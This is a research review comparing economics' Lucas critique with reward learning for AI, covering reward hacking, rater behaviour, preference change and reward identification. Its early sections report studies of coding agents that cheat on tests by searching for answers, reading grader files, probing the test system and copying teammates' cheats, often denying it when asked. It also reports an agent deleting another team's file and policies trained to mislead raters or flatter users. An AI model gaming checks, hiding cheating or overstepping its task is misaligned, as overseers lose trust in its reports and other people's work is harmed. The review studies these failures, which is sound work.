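Developers who reward a coding agent for passing automatic tests need the link between passing and correctness to survive training, even though they use no model of raters' preferences that could be wrong. That link is usually strong among programs that people write in good faith, because solving the problem is the obvious way to pass. But it depends on how people write programs as well as on the tests, which makes it a reduced-form relation. Most test suites check only some of what a correct program has to do. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so its verdict means the same thing regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

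*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often a pass meant a genuine solution, using 22 leading models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so about 63% of passes were genuine. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from files belonging to the test system. Kouremetis then told them not to cheat, and in a third condition also listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

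Only the instructions changed in this experiment, and they changed what a pass meant. The tasks, models and checker stayed the same. Kouremetis audited each of the 1,518 attempts individually, so random error in the checker is an unlikely explanation, and the link itself seems to have changed. However, the 63% figure depends on what counts as cheating. Without an instruction against it, a model could reasonably treat looking up a published solution as allowed. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports a similar finding from the UK's AI Security Institute. All five models the institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

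The link also depends on what other agents are doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier submissions, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Someone who measured how often passing work is correct when agents work alone could therefore badly overestimate how often it is correct when they work in a team. This is closer to Lucas's argument than most reward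 hacking is, because the agents change their behaviour in response to what they learn about which work gets accepted.

Cheating rates now vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

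Suppose two agents each solve 30% of tasks honestly and every cheating run passes. If one cheats in 0.8% of runs and the other in 62.8%, about 97% of the first agent's passes are genuine but only 32% of the second's. A developer therefore can't estimate how often a pass is genuine for one agent and apply that estimate to another. The low cheating rates at the top of the table also suggest that training on automatic checks doesn't have to break the link between passing and being correct, though they don't show how the developers achieved this. Better tests during training would preserve the original link, while training an agent not to exploit bad tests would change its behaviour and leave the tests just as weak.

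## When raters and users change in response to the model

Most of the experiments so far used a program instead of human raters, so the rating standards could not change. Human raters have limited time, and they notice changes in the answers they judge. If a policy learns to write answers that look good, raters may start to judge differently, making a reward model fitted to their earlier choices out of date. Of the failures compared here, this is the closest to the one Lucas described.

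Raters' and users' judgements can change because they pay attention to different things, such as checking an answer's sources instead of counting them, because they come to believe something new about the AI system, such as that it praises everyone, or because they come to want different things. Lucas could calculate how his consumer would respond because her tastes stayed the same while her spending rule changed. With raters and users, something that stays the same is easier to find when their attention or beliefs change than when their wants do.

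### Shortcuts that pay

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and the policy gives citations in 80% of its correct answers but only 20% of its wrong ones. A rater who approves every answer with citations and rejects the rest will be right 80% of the time without opening any sources. If the job pays $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, checking every answer properly would earn her 30 cents more per answer on average. If a check takes 45 cents' worth of her time, she is better off judging by citations alone.

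Training then teaches the policy to add citations to every answer, and 60% of the answers are still correct. If she keeps using her shortcut, she will approve everything and be right only 60% of the time. Checking would earn her an extra 60 cents per answer, so she should start to check. She values her time and pay as she did before, but she now rejects wrong answers with citations that she would previously have approved. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this kind of change a concept shift, as opposed to a change only in the mix of cases.

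The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker explained habits in much the same way. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe a shopper who looks around for the best price, then keeps going back to the same shop because searching is costly. The best number of purchases between searches is about

√(2C / (δ·p))

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price, and δ is the rate at which the shopper's price gets worse with each purchase. If a search costs 5, the price is 10 and δ is 1%, the shopper should search once every 10 purchases. If δ rises to 4%, the best interval falls to 5. For a rater, a search means checking whether citations still go with quality, and training a policy against her judgements makes her last check go out of date faster.

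The shopper in this formula knows how fast prices are changing, but a rater may not know that the policy has changed. In the example, about one in seven answers with citations was wrong before training, compared with four in ten afterwards. A rater who checked ten of the later answers would probably notice the change. If she never checks, and nobody tells her when she is wrong, she has no reason to give up the shortcut.

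There is good evidence that ordinary users rely on such signs. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed over 12,000 votes by people who asked a question and compared answers from two AI systems, most of which could search the web. Users favoured longer answers and answers with more citations. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which means that one extra unit on the study's standardised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. In a sample of about 800 conversations, users favoured irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as citations that supported the claim beside them (0.29).

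These are correlations, and longer answers may often be better. For simple factual questions, where a short answer can be complete, the coefficient for length was less than half as large. We would expect this if users treat length as a shortcut and sensibly give it more weight when it is a better sign of quality.

### From being fooled to catching on

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to human judgement when a policy trains against this sort of rule. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and were paid at the rates in the example above. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it.

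For the programming task, Wen and colleagues first watched the students work and found that the students tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore based the training reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. That result predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did. For the passages, they used two reward models, one fitted to judgements of the same kind of task and the other to general preferences between chatbot answers.

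| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate before training | Raters' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters were less accurate than random guessing. The trained policies had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests.

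The policies had only 7 billion parameters, and raters had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and parts of words). Even before the policies were trained, raters were close to guessing on the passages. Still, the experiment used real people and measured their approval separately from the correctness of what they approved. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, but on one benchmark the policy used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

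Wen and colleagues did not tell raters whether an output came from the policy before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice. The results therefore describe raters who were being fooled and had little chance to notice. The raters may have judged by the same rule throughout, and that rule may have worked less well on the new outputs. In that case only the policy changed, as happens when it pads its answers.

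Some groups of raters already discount signs of quality that are easy to produce. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who judged answers to scientific questions and could look at the cited sources. When an answer had more citations than the other by one standard deviation of the difference between paired answers, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. A similar increase in the variety of its sources raised the chance by 1.8 points. *SciArena* (2025), which collected the comparisons, found that researchers preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Its coefficient for length was 0.141, less than half the figure in *Search Arena*.

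This fits the idea that people rely less on an easy cue when they can check more easily or have more reason to. But the researchers differed from ordinary users in training and in the questions they judged, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone learned. Showing that would require following the same raters while a policy trained against their choices.

If raters do catch on, developers can refit the reward model, and the policy will be rewarded less for adding empty citations. Citations may then become informative again, and raters may go back to trusting them. To predict where this cycle ends, developers need to know how much effort checking takes and how much raters care about being right, as well as how raters judged last year's answers. They could estimate the first two by varying the pay and the time allowed. A structural model in Lucas's sense therefore looks more feasible for changes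 in raters' shortcuts than for other changes in raters.

### What users believe about the assistant

A user's judgement of an answer also depends on who seems to have written it. The same words of praise for a business plan are encouraging from an adviser who often criticises, but meaningless from one who praises every plan.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

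OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later.

All this could have happened without any user changing. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while users' ratings put it 2 points above. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points, but if they have a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. Users may always have liked some flattery, and OpenAI may just have given their ratings too much weight.

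In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery may work like inflation in Lucas's Phillips curve, which raises output only while it is unexpected. Users may value praise only while they take it as a judgement of their own work. If so, an early trial would show satisfied users, as OpenAI's did, but the gain would disappear once they came to expect the praise. The update was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI gives no figures for how ratings changed over that time, so we can't tell whether users were starting to discount the praise.

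Users may also change what they ask. OpenAI writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A rating scheme that worked well for recipes and spreadsheets may work badly for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, because the answer they want to hear can differ from the good one. Users' standards could stay the same while their questions moved away from the ones the developers had tested the scheme on.

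The wish for good advice could stay fixed when beliefs change, which makes this the closest parallel to Lucas's consumer and her permanent supplement. His advice that governments should tell people which rule they are following also applies here. Developers could tell raters what they have trained a policy to do, but a rater who knows that a policy was rewarded for sounding confident may distrust even the answers that deserve confidence.

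### Which preferences count?

When only a rater's shortcuts or beliefs change, we can say that a fooled rater was mistaken by her own standards. If a policy changes what people want, it is no longer clear whose standards to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalises this problem. Reinforcement learning usually scores every action with one fixed reward function, but in the paper's model the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which the AI system's actions can change.

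Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now hates the idea and scores each showing at −100. Showing him the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original state. Take showing nothing to be worth 0 to the original Bob. Over ten rounds, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

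| Who scores each round | Conspiracy theories every round | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in that round | 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods make this choice implicitly. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time uses Bob's score in each round. They liken standard RLHF to using his score at the end, because a rater judges an answer after reading it. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward by changing the rater's mind as they read, by flattering them or hiding information.

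Using Bob's original score corresponds to fitting a reward model once and then training on it for a long time. This looks safer because it removes the reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he is already one when the developers collect their data, the policy that scores best is to keep him that way. Refitting the reward model later might not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

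A system that follows a fixed standard can even change a person so that they no longer hold that standard. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

Shortening the system's planning horizon does not fully solve the problem either. When the reward is Bob's score in each round, converting him increases the total only if the system plans at least three rounds ahead, so a system that considers one answer at a time would not convert him. But a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to use clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this.

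Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as well off as if it did nothing. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories. But the same numbers could describe a man who finds classical music tedious and comes to love it after some lessons, and the rule would forbid those lessons too. They accept that their mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad, since a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

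Part of the difficulty comes from their definition of a cognitive state, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. If Bob has come to believe something false, we can still appeal to his wish to know the truth, which he probably had all along. We lack a standard that Bob would accept both before and after the change only if the change survives correct information. Their examples are also simple, with scores chosen by hand, so they show that these problems can arise but not how often real assistants change what people want. The experiment on misled raters and OpenAI's account don't show how often this happens either, because neither tracked what people wanted over time.

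Lucas relied on stable tastes both to predict how people would respond to a new government policy and to judge whether the policy had made them better off. With a good enough theory of how tastes change, we could make the predictions without assuming that tastes are stable. We could predict exactly when Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, but we would still need a standard for judging whether to make him one.

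### Can tastes serve as deep parameters?

Stigler and Becker would deny that the music lessons changed anyone's tastes. In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who has listened to a lot of good music gets more enjoyment from each hour of listening, and so listens more. Stigler and Becker propose treating all tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and accumulated skill.

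Stigler and Becker explain advertising by its effect on what people believe they are getting. Suppose a jar of cream costs 10 and a customer thinks it provides one unit of beauty. If an advertisement persuades her that it provides 1.25 units, the price of a unit of beauty seems to fall from 10 to 8, and she buys more. They add that her belief may be correct or incorrect. On this view, an assistant's confident tone advertises its advice by making each answer seem to contain more of what the user already wanted.

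This lets them separate cases that look the same in Carroll and colleagues' mathematics. The music lessons give a man a real skill that serves a taste he always had, while the conspiracy theories give Bob a false idea of how much understanding he is getting. But using this distinction requires knowing which beliefs are true and which skills are real, and a record of people's choices doesn't contain that information.

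Stigler and Becker's strongest argument is that a change in tastes can explain any behaviour, so the explanation rules nothing out, while a theory based on prices has to respect the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises. But economists can rarely observe a stock of musical skill either, and may be tempted to assume whatever amount fits the data. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that nobody can prove their thesis directly and that its value depends on how useful it is. Economists have since found reasons to doubt that even the standard deep parameters stay fixed.

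The opposing view is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. In one, held at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

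Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. People setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and not adjust far enough for the odds.

The gap can be very large. In another study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that was cheaper per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A developer who asks raters to pick the better answer could therefore learn a different ranking from one who asks them to score each answer.

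The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments intended to discredit the betting results, with thirteen possible objections in mind, but the reversals persisted. Other economists later eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Defenders of stable tastes can point to this later result. Perhaps people had real preferences all along and needed practice to express them.

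But raters don't work in markets like that. They seldom see the same answer twice or find out whether it helped anyone, and an inconsistent rating usually has no consequences for them. The markets may also have taught people to avoid losing money rather than helped them discover what they preferred. If so, the training would have created the consistent preferences, and anyone who trains raters to fit a model of preference faces the same problem.

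### Inconsistent raters

Data from real rating tasks partly support both sides. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a rater judged the same or similar material more than once. PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, contained 683 pairs of such ratings, and in about 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

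PluriHarms, which collected ratings of how harmful requests are, compared the scores raters gave to requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same rater's scores differed by no more than 15 points 71% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one technical wording and 0 in another. Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

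Some of this inconsistency may be due to carelessness, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persists among raters who pass attention checks. The researchers' judgement that two requests mean the same thing is also debatable, since a vaguer request could reasonably seem less dangerous. Most pairs of scores agreed. The researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and expect the most inconsistency on questions about values.

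Inconsistent ratings can still be invariant to the policy, however. A rater who scores greetings at random adds noise, but if she would score a new policy's greetings just as randomly, the policy has nothing to exploit. The reactor example is more worrying because the score seems to depend on wording, which the policy controls. If certain phrases make dangerous advice look harmless, training can make those phrases common. So a preference that people construct on the spot could still be usable, as long as they construct it the same way whatever the policy writes.

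Developers could test whether style alone affects raters' judgments. They could take advice from the starting policy, rewrite it in the trained policy's style without changing its content, and ask the same raters to judge both versions some weeks apart. Having raters judge an unchanged version twice would show how much of the difference was noise. If the rewritten advice did systematically better, the raters' choices would depend on style, which training can easily change, whether or not the raters have stable underlying tastes.

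## Whether preferences can be recovered from choices

Even if people have stable preferences and express them in the same way whatever a policy writes, developers see only their choices. To build a structural model in Lucas's sense, developers have to infer preferences from those choices, but quite different preferences can lead to the same choices. Economists call explanations that fit the same data equally well observationally equivalent. Rawat describes telling them apart as the defining challenge for economists, who mostly work with data from a world they don't control. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually had a simulator in which they could run any test they liked.

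Economists who study series of connected choices call their method dynamic discrete choice. The machine learning version is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations.

### One formula, several meanings

The economists' version grew out of Daniel McFadden's work on single choices in the early 1970s. Suppose option a gives a person r(a) + ε(a). Here r(a) is the part that an economist tries to estimate, and ε(a) is anything else that affects her at that moment, which she knows and the economist doesn't. She always picks the best option. If ε follows a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, independently for each option, the chance that she picks a is

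P(a) = exp(r(a)) / [sum of exp(r(b)) over all options b]

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In 1987 John Rust extended the formula to choices with later consequences, such as when to replace the engine of a bus. The reward r(a) gives way to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[V(s′)]

where s is the current situation, or state, s′ is the next one, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there, and β says how much the future counts.

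Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula in machine learning by looking for the most random behaviour that still matched certain averages in the data, such as how much of each trip drivers spent on motorways. Their method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the Pittsburgh taxi trips they had held back for testing. Preference training uses the formula twice, once to turn raters' comparisons into scores and again in the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights answers by exp(r/τ).

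Researchers use the same formula but disagree about what its randomness means. When the rater chooses the Zuma answer over the Ramaphosa answer, as she does 12% of the time, for McFadden the Zuma answer suited her better on those occasions, for reasons we can't observe. Some methods in inverse reinforcement learning treat such choices as mistakes, and others assume that she values variety for its own sake. Her choices alone don't show which interpretation is right, but the difference matters to anyone trying to give her what she wants.

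### Rewards that fit equally well

The reward r(s, a) = log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that a person takes action a in state s, fits anyone's behaviour perfectly. Finding it requires no knowledge of what they want. If someone takes the train 80% of the time and drives 20%, the rewards are log 0.8 and log 0.2, which the softmax choice rule turns back into 80% and 20%. Future states don't affect the calculation because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so every state has a value of log 1 = 0.

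This is an extreme case of a more general ambiguity. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the true reward with

r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

The change adds part of a reward early and subtracts it later. Over a whole course of action, these additions and subtractions cancel, except for −h at the starting state, which is the same for every plan. The ranking of plans therefore stays the same, and so does behaviour. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping, a way to help an AI system learn faster without changing what it should learn.

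Shaping is harmless only while actions keep leading to the same places. Suppose a person chooses between two buttons, with no discounting. Button A leads to room X, where the reward is 1, and button B leads to room Y, where it is 0. Shaping with h(X) = 1 and h = 0 everywhere else gives an equivalent reward, with 1 for pressing A and 0 in room X. Under the choice formula she presses A 73% of the time under either reward, and a third reward, log π, also fits her choices.

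| | True reward | Equivalent reward | log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing A | 0 | 1 | −0.31 |
| Pressing B | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Being in X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Being in Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for A, originally | 1 | 1 | −0.31 |
| Total for B, originally | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Total for A, after the rooms swap | 0 | 1 | −0.31 |
| Total for B, after the rooms swap | 1 | 0 | −1.31 |

Before the swap, A is better than B by exactly 1 under all three rewards, so no amount of data on her choices could distinguish the rewards. After the swap, the true reward favours B, but the other two still favour A because they use E[h(s′)] calculated for the old destinations. A reward of 1 for arriving in X, whichever button she pressed, would have remained correct after the swap.

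van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that log π is always the true reward after shaping of this kind, with h equal to the value of each state. It therefore mixes what a person wants with where she expects her actions to lead, much as the coefficients in Lucas's consumption equation mixed tastes with forecasts of income. Inferring a reward from choices, then, isn't enough to make a model structural. Rawat and Rust warn that a structural model with the wrong reward can fail in a new environment just as a reduced-form model does. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from city driving and then has to cope with rural traffic.

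### An ant with two disabled legs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated four-legged ant. Their method builds on GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell a demonstrator's behaviour from a learner's and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. The classifier's output depends on which states the demonstrator tends to reach, which in turn depend on the demonstrator's body and surroundings. Fu and colleagues split the output into a reward and a shaping term, hoping the shaping term would absorb whatever depended on the surroundings. In one version, the reward could depend only on the state, not the action.

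*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a reward was learned from a healthy simulated ant, two of the ant's legs were disabled, and the ant was trained again on the learned reward. The ant learned to crawl when the reward depended only on the state. An ant that kept the behaviour it had learned from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) failed, scoring −58.8.

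That comparison is a little unfair, because the GAIL ant reused its old behaviour instead of training again on a learned reward. A second experiment, in a maze, compares rewards more directly. After Fu and colleagues changed the maze, only their method with a reward that depended on the state alone consistently led the learner to the goal. Rewards that could also depend on the action encouraged the old, now blocked route. This is the same mistake as in the two-button example, where the reward attaches to pressing A instead of to being in X.

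*f-IRL* (2020) repeated the ant experiment with a different method of learning rewards. Its ant also learned to crawl, using the two disabled legs as supports. But the researchers could not match the performance that Fu and colleagues had reported for their method, so the general finding is better supported than the original result.

Fu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the outcome of every action is certain and the true reward depends only on the state. A task like running forward fits these conditions well. Rawat and Rust point out that most economic choices don't, since people usually care about the action itself, including its cost.

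### What it takes to identify a reward

With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers because the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 10 have to come from somewhere else. Economists often assume that the reward follows a formula with a few unknown coefficients, in which case the estimated rewards are only as accurate as that formula.

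#### A known reward for one action

The gap also closes if we know the reward for one action, called an anchor, in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people reading serialised fiction. Readers can stop at any point, so Lee, Sudhir and Wang use stopping as the anchor and assume its reward is zero.

Suppose a story has two chapters left. Readers who reach the last chapter read it 73% of the time, so reading it is worth 1 more than stopping. Readers who reach the chapter before it read that chapter 90% of the time, so reading it is worth 2.20 more than stopping. The chance to go on to the last chapter accounts for 1.31 of this, and the earlier chapter itself for 0.88.

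But stopping just before the end may be frustrating and really worth −1. Then the last chapter is worth 0 and the one before it 1.88. These rewards fit the same data perfectly. If the publisher cancels the last chapter, the first set of rewards predicts that 71% of readers will read the one before it, and the second predicts 87%. A wrong anchor doesn't worsen the fit, so the error shows up only when something changes.

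#### A second environment

We can also watch the same person in a different environment. If she switches to button B after the rooms swap, we know she wanted room X. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that observing choices in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant, provided actions lead to sufficiently different places in the two environments.

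"Sufficiently different" is a demanding condition in practice. Suppose that instead of swapping the rooms, we make each button lead to the wrong room 10% of the time. Someone who wants room X now presses A 69% of the time, and someone who just likes pressing A still presses it 73% of the time. It would take about 500 choices to separate these rates by two standard errors. After a full swap, the rates are 27% and 73%, and about four choices would be enough. The method also requires the person's preferences to stay the same in both environments, an assumption that an economist comparing two tax regimes would also have to make.

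#### Assumed beliefs

Both methods need to know where the person thinks her actions will lead. Economists usually assume rational expectations, as Lucas did. Suppose button A always leads to room X, but she believes it does so only half the time. She will press it 62% of the time, and an economist who assumes she is well informed will conclude that she values room X at 0.5 instead of 1. If she then learns the truth, she will press A more often than the economist expects.

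Sometimes we know the reward and can work out the beliefs instead. Professional tennis players, for example, presumably want to win. In a study cited by Rawat and Rust, Axel Anderson and colleagues took this as given, estimated what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve, and argued that mistaken beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. Without further assumptions, the same data could not have identified both what the players wanted and what they believed.

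#### Errors that carry over

Even a reward that meets these conditions is estimated with some error. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of using a reward from one environment to train a policy in another in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The usual way is to estimate the reward, freeze it and then train the policy, so an error in estimating values in the first environment affects the second roughly in proportion. Solving for both environments together removes this proportional effect, so an error of 0.1 has an effect closer to 0.01, though other errors remain. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. RLHF normally uses the first method, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. The joint method needs data from the new environment, which developers may not have when they fit the reward.

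### Questions that don't need the true reward

In the two-button example, all three rewards agreed that pressing A was better by 1, as long as the rooms stayed where they were. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every equivalent reward, because shaping changes the value of both by the same amount. We can therefore compare policies using log π without learning the true reward. The result requires that the discount factor stay the same and that actions lead to the same places as before.

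Equivalent rewards also give the same predictions when an option disappears. Suppose 60% of commuters drive, 30% take the train and 10% cycle. If the trains stop for a day, the formula predicts that 86% will drive and 14% will cycle. When the closure lasts longer, people's later choices change too, but van der Laan and colleagues show that equivalent rewards still give the same predictions.

But they agree only because they make the same assumption about noise. The formula treats ε as independent for each option, so it splits the train passengers between driving and cycling in the existing six-to-one ratio. If most train passengers don't own a car, far more than 14% of commuters will cycle or stay at home.

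Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues also found in 2021 that some important what-if questions have the same answer under every equivalent reward, while the answers to others depend on the assumption used to choose one. An economist can therefore check whether a question needs the true reward before making assumptions to find it, an approach similar to Marschak's Maxim.

Rawat and Rust describe a large application in which researchers at Google estimated route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The recommendations cover largely the same roads on which travellers made their choices, so an equivalent reward may serve almost as well as the true one. Using the same model to plan a new road network would be riskier.

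### What comparisons of single answers identify

A reward model for single answers avoids much of this problem. If a conversation ends after one answer, there is no next state, so the shaping ambiguity reduces to a constant for each question. Bradley-Terry scores do not determine this constant, but it doesn't affect the policy that training produces.

The sizes of the differences still depend on what developers assume about noise. If raters prefer one answer to another 73.1% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the gap 1. If they prefer it 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9. Normally distributed noise, scaled to give the same gap of 1 in the first case, fits the same choices equally well but makes the second gap only 5.0. With τ = 1, training on the Bradley-Terry scores would increase the odds of the better answer over the worse one in the second case by about 6.6 times as much as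 training on the scores from normal noise.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that comparisons can identify scores without assuming a particular shape for the noise, up to a constant for each question and one common scale, provided the comparisons are varied enough. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. The score gap between A and B must then equal the gap between B and C, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. Raters' choices between A and C therefore show how often they pick the higher-scored answer when the gap doubles. Enough chains like this determine the shape of the noise. The common scale doesn't matter if developers set a limit on the KL divergence instead of fixing τ.

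This is more general, but Kallus still assumes that the noise has the same shape for every question and pair of answers. Raters may agree 95% of the time about a small arithmetic slip and 60% of the time about advice that could end a marriage. If the noise is larger for the advice, the difference in value could also be larger, despite the smaller majority. The method also requires each answer to have a single score, which is impossible when preferences are cyclic.

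Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method from 2023, trains the policy directly on comparisons and treats log(π/π_ref), multiplied by a constant, as the implied reward. This is valid for single answers, for the reasons above. But the implied reward is just log π minus log π_ref, times a constant, so there is no more reason to trust it than log π when what follows an answer changes.

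### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Conversations with an assistant often last several turns, and a rater may judge an answer partly by where it is likely to lead. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two accounts of how people judge short stretches of behaviour. In the usual account, which they call partial return, people add up the rewards within each stretch. In their alternative, people judge each stretch by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones.

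They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no damage, so it has the higher partial return. Most people would surely prefer the second, as the regret account predicts.

Knox and colleagues also show that preferences based on partial return can fail to identify even the best policy. Suppose someone can take a certain 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Someone who compares outcomes without error will prefer a win to 0 and 0 to a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. In another example, an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between stretches of equal length, but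 the agent now gains by never reaching the goal.

Regret has neither problem. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, it identifies a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They also asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The regret account predicted these judgements better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

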